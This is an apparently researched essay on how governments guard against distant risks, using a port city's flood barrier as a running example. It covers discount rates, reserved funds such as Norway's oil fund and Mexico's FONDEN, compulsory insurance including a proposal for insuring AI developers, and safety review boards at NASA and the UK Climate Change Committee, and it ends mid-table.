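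American rates have moved the other way. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues separate guidance for regulations and public spending, and the Biden administration revised both in 2023. In 2025, an executive order by President Trump restored the 2003 guidance for regulations, which discounts effects on consumption at 3% and effects on investment at 7% (EDGI, *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). For public spending, OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) had combined a riskless rate of 2% with a risk premium of 1.1%. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked that guidance in April 2025 and restored the 1992 version, which has a standard rate of 7%.

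| Where the rate applies | Previous rate | Current rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK public projects, headline rate | 3.5% | 3% (from October 2026) |
| US federal regulations | 2% (2023) | 3% and 7% (from 2025) |
| US public investment | 3.1% (2023) | 7% (from 2025) |

OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) also lists lower rates, from 3.4% to 4.1% before adjusting for inflation. Agencies use them for choices such as whether to lease or buy, but they do not apply to regulations or to benefit-cost analysis of public investment. Federal water projects have their own rate, which is 3.25% for the 2026 fiscal year (Bureau of Reclamation, *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning*, 2026).

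These differences could decide whether the port city's barrier goes ahead. The consultancy Michael Baker International (2026) warned applicants for federal disaster-mitigation grants in a webinar that the rate was back at 7% and that projects would need "stronger, more immediate benefits". The barrier fails at 7% but passes at the 3.25% used for federal water plans, with benefits worth $282 million against a cost of $200 million.

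Discount rules that give weight to the future do not always last. Britain's lasted for over two decades, but the American guidance for public spending lasted only 17 months before a new administration withdrew it with a memo. Officials may also ignore a rule that is still in force. The Green Book allows them to give extra weight to benefits for poorer people, but Freeman and Groom found that they do so inconsistently. Some other governments let departments adjust the discount rate for a project's risk, but Freeman and Groom describe uptake as patchy there too, even in departments that would have gained from it.

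### The Paradox of Doom

The chance of extinction is a reason to discount the future, so people who come to think extinction more likely may care less about what happens in fifty years and become less willing to pay for safety. The economists Growiec and Prettner call this the paradox of doom.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, humanity faces the same chance of extinction, M, in every period, and each person also faces the same chance of dying, m, whatever their age. They leave out every other source of impatience. A selfish person doesn't care whether she dies alone or with everyone else. She therefore gives consumption t periods from now a weight of (1 − M)^t × (1 − m)^t, because she can enjoy it only if she and humanity both survive until then.

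Extinction risk affects how much weight someone gives to future consumption if she cares about her descendants as much as herself. Her children carry on consuming if she dies, but not if humanity goes extinct. When births exactly replace deaths, her own mortality drops out of the calculation, and the weight she gives to consumption in t years is (1 − M)^t, where M is the annual probability of extinction. If M rises from 0.1% to 1%, the weight she gives to consumption in fifty years falls from 95% to 61%.

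That follows from the assumptions, but the conclusion about prevention does not, because nobody in the model can spend anything to reduce M. Growiec and Prettner instead give a verbal argument that impatient people invest less in whatever pays off later. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk of extinction. This exception is large, because people who pay for such measures usually do so because they expect them to work.

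The result is less tidy when the model includes a preventive measure. If each year that humanity survives counts as one unit of value, the expected future is worth 100 units at a constant extinction risk of 1% a year, and 1,000 units at 0.1%. A measure that cuts this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth 0.1 units in the more dangerous world and 1 unit in the safer one. The paradox holds in this case, because something else will probably destroy humanity before long in the more dangerous world.

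If the measure instead halves this year's risk, it is worth half a unit in both worlds, because the dangerous world has a shorter future to save but more risk to remove, and the two effects cancel out. The paradox also weakens if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for the next decade and 0.1% from then on. Cutting this year's risk by a tenth of a point is then worth about 0.9 units, roughly nine times as much as when the risk stays at 1% for ever. Someone who thinks humanity is in an unusually dangerous period therefore has a strong reason to pay for safety.

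Growiec and Prettner's mechanism is a doubtful explanation for why humanity now spends too little on preventing catastrophes, though they suggest it is part of the reason. They write in the same paper that governments behave as if the risk of extinction were about zero, and people cannot become impatient because of a risk they ignore. The mechanism is more plausible as a warning to campaigners that telling people they are probably doomed may backfire unless the message comes with a measure people believe will help.

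### Posterity impact statements

A discount rate affects only the costs and benefits that officials include in an appraisal. To make officials look further ahead, John and MacAskill would require a posterity impact statement for any proposed law with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. The statement would have no fixed time horizon. Its writers could leave out a distant effect only if they had no reason to think it more likely under the proposal than under the alternative.

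The proposal has a soft and a hard form. In the soft form, legislators who back a harmful bill face only embarrassment, since their opponents can quote the statement against them. In the hard form, they face a formal penalty, such as paying an insurance premium that covers the expected damage. John and MacAskill would let a bill's expected long-term benefits offset its costs, so that legislators can also gain from thinking ahead.

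The House of Lords bill they cite as a precedent, Lord Bird's Well-being of Future Generations Bill, was broader. It would have applied whenever a public body proposed a change in spending or policy, and the body would have had to explain in each assessment how it planned to reduce any harm. Even with the option of giving reasons instead, this would have produced many documents, and officials writing hundreds of them are likely to fall back on standard wording. Wales already requires its public bodies to consider future generations.

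John and MacAskill model their proposal on environmental impact assessments, which governments across North America, Europe and Australia require for projects that may damage the environment. They say developers must commit to a plan for reducing the damage, and may be liable in court if the assessment is inaccurate or they abandon the plan. But they offer no evidence that these assessments have changed decisions. American federal law mainly requires agencies to study the environmental harm. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that an agency that has properly done so may decide that other benefits outweigh the harm.

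An assessment can still matter under such a law, because opponents can use what it reveals, and an agency that skips it can lose in court. But the threat of a lawsuit gives officials a reason to write a thorough document, which they can do without choosing a less harmful project. A binding plan to reduce the damage is more likely to change what a developer builds. Posterity statements have the further problem that nobody can check a forecast about 2076 while its author is still in office, whereas an inspector can check within a few years whether a developer has replanted a wood.

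### Risks that nobody has estimated

Discounting starts from an expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the council is appraising the sale of the strip of shore where the barrier would stand. The officials know the sale price, but nobody has estimated the chance that the city will need the land. The appraisal therefore leaves out that risk, which has the same effect as valuing it at zero, and lowering the discount rate from 7% to 1.5% would not change the result.

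This gap is widest for dangers that have never happened. Growiec and Prettner observe that people easily dismiss human extinction as speculative because it has no precedent, although nobody could be around to study it afterwards. Freeman and Groom accept that standard discounting does not suit every decision. They want officials to analyse welfare effects directly when those effects are more than 125 years away, or when a project is large enough to transform the economy. For irreversible steps, they recommend real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open.

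The council could use a simple version of this without knowing the probability. Suppose the sale would bring in $20 million, and that without the land a barrier begun in fifteen years would cost an extra $400 million. At 3%, that extra cost is worth about $257 million today, so selling is a mistake if the chance of needing the land is more than about 8%. Engineers who refuse to give a precise probability may still be willing to say whether it is above 8%. But someone has to think of the danger first, and no discount rate or impact statement can make up for it if nobody at city hall does.

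## Can money be set aside for distant risks and stay there?

An appraisal can show that the port city's flood barrier is worth its $200 million price, but it doesn't provide the money. Work on the barrier has to start in about fifteen years. A council that begins saving now can spread the cost, but it has to rely on three or four later councils not to spend the savings on something else.

Suppose the council pays $6 million of port fees into a reserved budget at the end of each year, and the fund earns 3% a year after inflation. After fifteen years, when construction is due to begin, it holds about $112 million. If one council empties the fund after ten years to repair roads and payments then resume, it holds about $32 million at that date.

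The designers of such a fund have to decide where its income comes from and who may release the money. A fixed share of port fees arrives every year without a vote, whereas supporters have to argue for a grant from the general budget again each spring. If the council can release the money by an ordinary vote, it could divert it in the next budget. An independent board might protect the fund better, but it could also refuse to spend when it should.

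A fund's rules can limit discretion over spending by setting a trigger. For example, they might release money when a harbour gauge shows that the sea has risen by 20 centimetres. A gauge reading is hard to fake, but it may reach that mark too late for builders to finish in time. The fund's designers also have to specify what it takes to change the rules. If the rules are hard to change, any mistakes in them will be hard to correct.

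An organisation can set aside resources other than money, as OpenAI did when it pledged computing power to safety research in 2023. But national funds have a longer record, and five of them made very different choices.

| Fund | Source of income | How money comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund | The state's net income from oil and gas | Parliament votes a transfer to the national budget |
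| Mexico's FONDEN | A minimum share of the federal budget | A measured hazard passes a threshold, then officials assess the damage |
| US Prevention and Public Health Fund | A yearly sum fixed in a 2010 law | Congress or the health department allocates it |
| US Nuclear Waste Fund | A fee on nuclear electricity | Congress votes to spend it |
| US disaster mitigation set-aside (BRIC) | Up to 6% of estimated disaster aid, plus direct grants from Congress | The disaster agency selects projects and signs agreements |

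None of the five funds had constitutional protection, and the national legislature could change the rules of each by ordinary legislation. Legal form alone therefore can't explain why some kept their money and others lost it.

### Norway spends the return and keeps the capital

Norway discovered a large oil field in the North Sea in 1969, and in 1990 its parliament created a fund to hold the state's proceeds. The first deposit came in 1996. The fund, now called the Government Pension Fund Global, invests only abroad. This keeps oil money from overheating a small economy and makes it harder for ministers to use the fund to prop up Norwegian companies.

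Norway's parliament may legally withdraw any amount from the country's oil fund, but a political guideline adopted in 2001 says that governments should, over time, spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments first put that return at 4% a year and lowered it to 3% in 2017. Spending went above 4% in the early years, after share prices fell, and again during the financial crisis in 2009. In 2020, as the pandemic hit, the state made net withdrawals of about 300 billion kroner. The guideline allows extra spending in bad years, and governments later returned to the limit. At the end of 2024 the fund held about 19.7 trillion kroner, or roughly $1.7 trillion.

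The guideline has survived several changes of government, but it has also been easy to keep. In 2001, 4% of the fund was about 25 billion kroner. By the end of 2024, 3% was about 590 billion, so each government could usually spend more than the one before without breaking the rule. Politicians in a country with a smaller windfall, or one already in debt, would have to make a harder sacrifice.

Norway's fund also has no single purpose for opponents to attack. Britain took oil from the North Sea too but set up no national fund of this kind, so the Norwegian arrangement probably changed what happened to the money. However, the rule doesn't oblige anyone to prepare for a particular danger, and a Norwegian government could neglect its dikes for thirty years without breaking it.

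### Mexico abolished a fund that worked

Mexico created FONDEN, its natural disaster fund, in 1996 to pay for rebuilding public infrastructure and poor people's homes. The federal budget law required at least 0.4% of each year's budget to go to FONDEN and two related funds, including a much smaller one for prevention. After heavy rain, a municipality qualified for reconstruction money if measured rainfall passed a threshold based on the local historical record.

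That rainfall threshold allowed researchers to test whether the money helped. The main study, *Rules for Recovery* (del Valle, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2020), uses a regression discontinuity design, which here means comparing municipalities slightly above the threshold with those slightly below it. Both groups had nearly the same storms, but only the first was eligible for aid, so the fund is the likely reason for any difference in recovery. Comparing all the places that received aid with all those that didn't would be misleading, because the places that received aid had suffered worse storms.

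Few Mexican municipalities have frequent economic accounts, so the researchers measured recovery by the brightness of night lights in satellite images. According to the Financial Protection Forum, the data covered 2004 to 2013, when most of the spending went on roads and heavy rain caused 68% of the events that FONDEN supported. For one year after a disaster, eligible municipalities were 6% brighter than ineligible ones. Most of the gains probably went to the places least able to recover on their own.

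A 6% increase in a municipality's brightness doesn't mean a 6% increase in its income. De Janvry, del Valle and Sadoulet estimated in *Insuring Growth*, an earlier version of the work, that the money raised local economic activity by 2% to 4% in the following year, with effects lasting up to eighteen months. Growth in construction employment rose by 76%, slightly before the wider recovery, as one would expect if roads were rebuilt first. A brief of the same title by de Janvry and colleagues (2015) put the average benefit at 1.3 times the cost. In VoxDev's *Speeding up recovery* (2022), del Valle claimed more cautiously that the programme was worth at least what it cost.

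The design is convincing for towns near the rainfall threshold, but less informative about places that a hurricane flattened, or about earthquakes. It also measures the value of rebuilding quickly rather than of preventing the damage, and the estimated return is well below those for American preparedness spending. Still, few reserved budgets have evidence this good.

Del Valle and colleagues also document how FONDEN's rules shielded the money from political abuse. Because rainfall measurements determined which places qualified, the fund couldn't favour those that voted for the president's party, as American disaster relief did.

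None of this protected FONDEN. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador argued that Mexico's public trusts were opaque and corrupt, and in October 2020 his allies in Congress voted to abolish 109 of them, including FONDEN. The trusts held about 68 billion pesos, and the government wanted money for the pandemic. It continued to pay for disasters from the annual budget, where officials had more say over who received what. When Hurricane Otis wrecked much of Acapulco in October 2023, the government had to draw up a recovery plan without the fund.

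FONDEN's rules limited what officials could do with the money from one storm to the next, but they couldn't stop a legislature from closing the fund. Evidence of its benefits didn't save it either. The people who gained most lived in scattered, badly hit municipalities, and most of them would not have known in 2020 that they were going to need it.

### Money diverted and money left idle

The US Congress created the Prevention and Public Health Fund in 2010, as part of President Obama's health reform, to pay for work such as vaccinating people and reducing smoking. The law supplied money automatically, without a new vote each year, starting at $500 million and rising to $2 billion a year from 2015.

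Congress started taking money back within two years. In February 2012 it cut $6.25 billion from the fund over the following nine years, more than a third of what was due, to help keep the fees that Medicare pays doctors from falling. In 2013 the administration that had championed the fund used about $450 million of it to help people enrol in the new health insurance. A 2016 law took another $3.5 billion, partly to offset spending on medical research.

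Patients, doctors or researchers were asking for money for each of these purposes at the time, but the people whom a prevention programme would keep healthy in 2030 could not know who they were. American budget rules added to the temptation to take money from the fund, because legislators who want to spend more must find savings elsewhere, and a large sum promised for future years is a convenient source. Congress also used the fund to replace part of the ordinary budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, so money can stay in a reserved budget without adding to the total.

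The money in the Nuclear Waste Fund stayed there, but the fund failed in another way. Under a 1982 law, nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they sold, and the Department of Energy promised to start collecting their used fuel by 31 January 1998. The companies that produced the waste were paying in advance for a danger that will last for thousands of years, and the income didn't depend on a yearly vote.

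But the country never settled where to put the waste. In 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state fought the plan for decades, and the Obama administration abandoned it. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the department to propose ending the fee because the department had no adequate estimate of what disposal would cost. The fee fell to zero in May 2014. The fund still holds more than $40 billion, and the waste remains at sites around the country. Taxpayers have paid the companies more than $10 billion in damages because the government missed its deadline.

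The balance is also less secure than it looks, because the fund holds US Treasury bonds and has therefore lent its money to the same government that owes the repository. To spend the $40 billion, Washington would have to tax, borrow or cut other spending. The port city would have the same problem if it lent its barrier savings to its own roads department, because the council of 2041 would have to raise the cash again. Norway avoids this by holding foreign shares and bonds, which are claims on people outside the country.

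### Cancelling a programme without a vote

The most recent American test concerns money for reducing disaster damage. The Congressional Research Service explains that a 2018 law lets the President set aside an amount equal to 6% of the estimated federal aid for each major disaster, so each disaster helps pay for protection against later ones. Aid for COVID-19 greatly enlarged the account. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began awarding the money through its Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) programme, and a 2021 law added $200 million a year for five years.

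According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026), states and cities requested $15.7 billion in the programme's first four annual rounds, and FEMA selected projects worth $4.6 billion. By 29 March 2026 it had committed only $1 billion of that. Applicants often need permits before they can sign a final agreement, and the process can take years. The delay left about $3.6 billion at risk when a new administration took office.

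FEMA's acting head cancelled the next round in April 2025 and told staff not to award projects already selected. The agency called the programme "wasteful and ineffective" and tried to move more than $4 billion back into the general disaster account. An earlier programme, Project Impact, was cancelled in 2001.

A group of states sued over the termination of BRIC in July 2025, and FEMA then told the court that it had not ended the programme. On 5 August the judge barred the agency from spending the money on anything else, and FEMA returned it to the mitigation account. On 11 December, Stearns (2025), in *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*, ruled the termination unlawful. Congress had forbidden FEMA to substantially reduce its main functions, which include protection against future disasters. Congress had also barred the agency from shifting money between grant programmes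 and guaranteed the states a minimum each year. Stearns thought the $4 billion would have been unavailable without the August order.

The court's ruling didn't restart the work. In February, two FEMA officials said the agency had taken no apparent steps to revive the programme, according to Mother Jones' *Federal program that helps cities prep for disaster stays frozen* (2026). The judge had to issue a second order on 6 March. Stearns's *Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order* (2026) acknowledged that FEMA had kept the money in the right account but found that it had not followed several other instructions. On 25 March the agency opened a $1 billion round covering two years. FEMA (2026) set a deadline of 23 July and limited any one applicant to 15% of the total. CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026) reported that the new terms also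 ended support for mitigation planning.

By the autumn the programme was open but making little progress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a national backlog of $2.2 billion in September, according to CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects*. Emergency management officials told CBS News that FEMA had approved none of California's pending BRIC projects this year and that some communities had given up. An auditor said many projects could not continue because their costs had doubled. FEMA accepted the auditors' recommendations and said it was looking for ways to speed up its reviews. It has also invited another set of applications.

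The court could protect money far more easily than it could make an agency build anything. Stearns did not order FEMA to approve any particular grant, because the law leaves that choice to the agency. The law doesn't guarantee new deposits either. The 2018 law says that the President "may" set aside the 6%, and the Congressional Research Service found no additions after March 2025. The balance in its April 2026 report was still $5.1 billion, but without new deposits the account will eventually run out, even if none of the money is diverted.

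Projects with signed grant agreements fared better than those that had only been selected. FEMA told the court that it was still paying what it owed under existing grants, although officials in California later described those payments as slow. This is a reason for the port city to commit its savings to contracts as soon as the engineers know enough to write them.

### Should a council bind its successors?

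The cases so far all treat lost money as a failure. A supporter of elected government could object that voters choose a new council so that it can change things. If an earlier council has locked up part of the budget, the votes of residents who want a hospital instead may no longer decide the matter. The fund's purpose may also become outdated, as Hale's institutional lag implies, if engineers find that the river now threatens the city more than the sea does.

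The Nuclear Waste Fund partly supports this objection. The 1987 law tied the programme to one site, and when that site became politically impossible, the money could not be spent elsewhere. Critics of FONDEN and BRIC could also make some legitimate complaints. Public trusts can hide bad spending, and a programme that takes years to turn an award into a contract needs reform. But an application form can be simplified without freezing hundreds of projects, and the auditor who spoke to CBS News said that the administration had cancelled BRIC hastily, without much rationale.

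Failing to set money aside also constrains later governments. A council that inherits no savings and has five years to do fifteen years of work can't choose to build a barrier, even if its voters want one. Norway's government had more choices in 2020 because earlier governments had saved. The objection that a fund binds later governments is strongest when the money must go to a particular project and weakest when they can spend it on a broad purpose.

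The city could therefore reserve the money for "protection against flooding" and leave the design open. It could require a review of the purpose every ten years and let a later council redirect the fund through a separate public vote, after engineers have reported on the consequences. Norway openly lowered its fund's expected return from 4% to 3%, which strengthened the fund. Similarly, the BRIC ruling leaves Congress free to abolish the programme and FEMA free to replace it, but doesn't let FEMA shut it down alone.

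If the fund's purpose is as broad as "resilience", a determined council can justify spending the money on road resurfacing. Listing what the fund may never pay for would help, though no wording will stop a majority willing to repeal the whole rule.

### Charging for the loss through insurance

Compulsory insurance can make someone pay for a future loss without the government having to guard a fund. Suppose a company runs a chemical depot in a port. Each year there is a 1% chance of an explosion that would do $500 million of damage to the neighbourhood, but the company owns only $50 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because the explosion would bankrupt it and leave its neighbours to bear most of the loss.

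A safety system costing $1 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $2.5 million of expected damage a year, but the company's own expected loss would fall by only $250,000, so on these figures it won't buy the system. If the law required the company to insure against the full $500 million, a fair premium would be about $5 million a year before the insurer's costs, and the safety system would cut it to $2.5 million. The company would then save money by buying the system, because the risk of a disaster that may be decades away would already be part of its annual costs.

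This depends on the insurer noticing the safety system. If the premium is the same either way, the company has no reason to pay for the system. It may even become more careless because it no longer stands to lose its own $50 million, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can inspect clients, charge less for safer practice, make clients bear part of each loss or refuse to cover them. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation.

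Insurers can be short-sighted too. With a 1% yearly risk, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without an explosion. An insurer that charges the depot half the fair premium will win its business and most likely report a decade of profits. Trout notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risk to gain market share, and even encouraging clients to tick boxes or hide information. An insurer that sells cover one year at a time also has little reason to reward an investment that will prevent losses in twenty years, because the client may have left by then.

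Trout concludes that insurance could reduce harm most in catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers who fear a product is faulty can stop buying it, which gives the maker a reason to be careful, but the depot's neighbours have no such power. He applies the same argument to the companies building the most advanced AI systems. They are racing for market share, and when one pays for safety research, its rivals benefit too. He also thinks the companies' founders tend to be overconfident.

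He doesn't expect the ordinary insurance market to correct this. He proposes that the law require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic losses that policies usually exclude, through a single specialised insurer. He thinks a broad requirement for shallow cover would be worse. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the companies it covers. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others, since one company's disaster would cost them all, and no competing insurer could undercut the price. The rules would bar a company from using an insurer that it alone owned, because the company would still bear the risk itself.

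Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if AI insurance grew, though he states that it did not fund the research. He bases his proposal on economic theory and the record of other industries, and has no results from AI yet to support it.

American nuclear power offers a partial precedent. The law requires the operator of a large reactor to carry $500 million of private liability cover. If an accident causes more damage than this covers, every operator may owe up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, so each has a stake in how the others behave. But the law caps the industry's total liability at roughly $16 billion, and premiums don't reflect damage above that.

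For AI, the hardest part would be setting the price of insurance. Insurers can estimate the cost of house fires from records of thousands of them, but nobody has a comparable record for a new technology. A specialised insurer might have to rely on inspections and on its power to refuse cover. If the law forbids a company to operate without cover, a refusal stops its work until it fixes the problems inspectors found.

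## When does a review board change a decision?

An insurer can halt a company's work by refusing cover, but it does so to protect its own money, whereas the members of a review board don't need to have money at stake. Armed forces use such boards to review new weapons, and some AI companies have set up their own. NASA and the UK Climate Change Committee have much longer public records.

Suppose that during construction of the port city's flood barrier, tests show that the steel in one gate is weaker than the design requires. Replacing it would take eight months. The project director has promised to finish before the next election, and the city has used weak steel before without trouble. If she decides that the gate is unsafe, she also has to explain the delay. A board that judges the steel but isn't responsible for the schedule or budget does not face this conflict. It can also resist the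 habit, which Levinthal and March described, of learning only from what has gone well so far.

Whether a board can change a decision depends on how it is set up. If the director appoints the members and pays them from her budget, they may be slow to criticise her. If they see only the slides she prepares, they will miss whatever she missed. A board that meets only when she calls it may never hear about the steel, so the council could require a review whenever a test result falls below the design standard. If the board publishes its advice and she rejects it, councillors and reporters can ask why. The board's influence also depends on whether she can ignore its advice, must answer it in public, or cannot install the gate until the board agrees.

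### Challenger and the missing safety staff

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that freezing temperatures overnight would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged the advice. The data were incomplete, and the launch had already been delayed several times. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

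NASA employed safety specialists, but nobody had invited one to the teleconference. The Rogers Commission, which investigated for the president, recommended a safety office that would report directly to NASA's administrator, have authority across the agency and be independent of the programmes it oversaw.

NASA created the office that July, but it had little independence, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Its head had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency, and safety staff still depended on other programmes and centres for money. In 1990, congressional auditors found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to judge, and suggested paying for safety centrally. NASA never did, so each programme went on deciding how much safety work to "buy".

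The shuttle flew without another fatal accident for the rest of the 1990s, while its budget and workforce shrank by 40%, according to Warwick of FlightGlobal. In 1996 NASA began handing much of the work to a single contractor and dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. Its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the change and found no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team found that managers were using past success to justify taking more risk.

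In April 2002 the panel's departing chair, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been so concerned about shuttle safety. He worried less about the next few flights than about later ones, because nobody would know when the margin of safety had become too small. The same year, a task force proposed giving independent safety staff one of the "three keys" needed to approve a launch, which would have let them stop any flight.

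### Columbia and the authority that NASA did not quite create

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance matter. Engineers studying the strike wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers saw no need for them. Without pictures, the engineers could not show that the damage was serious. The wing failed during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

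The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety organisation could not object effectively. The shuttle programme manager had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center, a single official advised the programme on safety while also representing the centre and headquarters, and before each launch he had to provide an independent assessment of his own activities. Safety staff who wanted to argue usually had less information than the managers they disagreed with.

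The investigators preferred the US Navy's arrangement. A submarine programme manager who wants to relax a safety requirement needs approval from the separate organisations that set the requirement and check compliance. The director of the Navy's nuclear reactor programme serves for at least eight years. By 2003 the nuclear fleet had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Air Force pays the non-profit Aerospace Corporation to verify its rockets, and 2.9% of those rockets failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones. Independent checking probably explains only part of that gap, because military and commercial customers buy different rockets and spend different amounts on testing.

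The investigators recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority for the shuttle. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," one of them, Stephen Turcotte, told reporters. According to the text that Spaceflight Now reproduced, the authority would set the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body able to waive a standard. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

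NASA reported in 2004 that it had formed an Engineering and Safety Center to run independent tests and analyses. It later gave "technical authority" to engineering, safety and medical officials outside each programme. They can refuse to waive a requirement and can appeal as far as the administrator, who makes the final decision. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might again break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery returned safely. He had argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the heat shield was damaged, and that a delay would leave less time for the remaining flights.

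Schedule pressure had again counted against a warning, but this time the people giving it took part in the decision and recorded their dissent, and Griffin had to defend his choice, none of which was true for the Challenger engineers. But the arrangement has not stopped NASA from favouring its own projects. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule lost part of its propulsion while carrying two astronauts to the space station, and NASA cautiously sent it back empty. When the present administrator, Jared Isaacman, released an investigation in February 2026, he said that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and that the agency should have classed the flight as a serious mishap from the start (*NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026)).

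### The panel's warnings about the Moon

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel can advise NASA but cannot block its decisions. Congress set it up after a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967. Its members watch NASA make decisions, talk to employees and contractors, hold public meetings and report each year to Congress and NASA's administrator.

The case of Artemis III, which NASA had planned as the first crewed Moon landing since 1972, shows how hard the panel's influence is to measure. The mission would have used a new lander, new spacesuits and refuelling in space, all for the first time. According to ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*, the panel brought up the number of "firsts" in its 2023 report and again in December 2025. On 25 February 2026, it called the mission high risk and doubted that a lander could be ready within a few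 years (*NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*).

Two days later Isaacman changed the plan. Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practise docking with the landers, and a landing will follow in 2028. He told reporters that the changes "directly go to the points" the panel had raised, but said that NASA had not worked on the changes with the panel and that the points were "pretty obvious" (CBS News' *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program amid safety concerns, delays*). NASA can hardly have redesigned a Moon programme in two days, so the published report probably did not prompt the change. But the points had been just as obvious in 2023, and earlier administrators had kept the plan. Most likely, a new administrator wanted a safer sequence, and years of public warnings made it easier for him to drop a landing his predecessors had promised.

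In October the panel welcomed the change and turned to the landing, now called Artemis IV. Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* that panel members will recommend re-examining the mission's objectives. One member said they had been told that fuelling the SpaceX lander would take 22 launches, though Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says six to eight. NASA requires one uncrewed landing first, but no test of lifting off and returning to lunar orbit. Isaacman wants astronauts on the Moon before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China gets there, so the panel is again arguing against a deadline.

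### Carbon budgets set twelve years ahead

The UK Climate Change Committee reviews national policy on climate change, whose harms will unfold over decades. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to cap greenhouse gas emissions for successive five-year periods. These caps are called carbon budgets, and each must be set about twelve years before its period begins. The Committee recommends the level of each cap, and ministers may choose a different level if they publish their reasons. The Committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, and ministers must reply by 15 October.

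This duty to respond has worked best on the caps. In February 2025 the Committee recommended limiting emissions in 2038–42 to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a cut of about 87% from 1990 levels. The government accepted the recommendation, as governments had with the earlier budgets, and Parliament passed it into law on 24 June 2026. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had resigned two days before. A government would normally put off a decision about 2040 in such a week, but the Act set a deadline of 30 June.

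Ministers can easily agree to an emissions cap for 2040, because other people will have to meet it. Their record on the measures needed now is weaker. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) shows that Britain met its first three carbon budgets and is on track for the fourth, with emissions at half their 1990 level. Almost half of the fall since 2008 came from electricity supply, as wind and solar farms replaced coal plants. No one knows how much of this ministers would have done without the Committee.

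Britain has also promised to cut emissions by 68% by 2030, which would require almost doubling the pace of cuts. According to Gulf News' *UK must speed up switch to electric to hit climate goals*, the government has credible plans, or plans with some risk, for about 58% of the cuts it needs. Carbon Brief reports that it has no plans for another 17%. The government also closed a scheme that had paid for about a third of the heat pumps fitted in existing homes over three years, and the Committee wants a replacement urgently.

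MPs who examined the new cap asked for more detail on how the government would meet it. Ministers rejected or deferred several of these requests, saying that the Act puts the delivery plan after the vote on the cap's level (Environmental Audit Committee's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026)). Parliament therefore approved the cap before seeing the plan for meeting it. The Committee has had less success with its advice on preparing for floods and heatwaves, where the Act sets no comparable cap. In November 2026, MPs on the ESNZ Committee, which covers energy and climate policy, said that the government's failure to act on that advice was already affecting people's welfare.

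Courts have enforced the Act, but mainly its rules on planning. In 2022 the High Court found the government's net zero strategy unlawful because the minister had approved it without knowing how much each policy would contribute. In 2024 it rejected the replacement because the next minister had assumed that every policy would achieve its full planned cuts. Campaign groups brought both cases, and neither judge told ministers to follow the Committee's advice. The third plan, published in October 2025, projects slower cuts in road transport and buildings than the second, partly because earlier progress was slow and partly because the government had lowered its ambitions. As with the frozen American disaster grants, judges could require a proper procedure but could not make the government willing to do the work.

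The Committee has lasted through seven prime ministers, so it does well on the second test, but its future is less secure than it was. Parliament passed the 2008 Act almost unanimously, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, pledged to repeal it if her party wins a majority. Ward (2025) disputes her reasons in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Beament reports in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* that Reform UK has also promised to abandon net zero policies. The next general election is due by August 2029, and a simple majority could then abolish the caps, the Committee and the duty to answer it.

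### Overruling a board in public

| Body | Who pays | When it reviews | If those in charge disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | NASA | Quarterly meetings and a yearly report | They proceed, and the panel can publish its objection |
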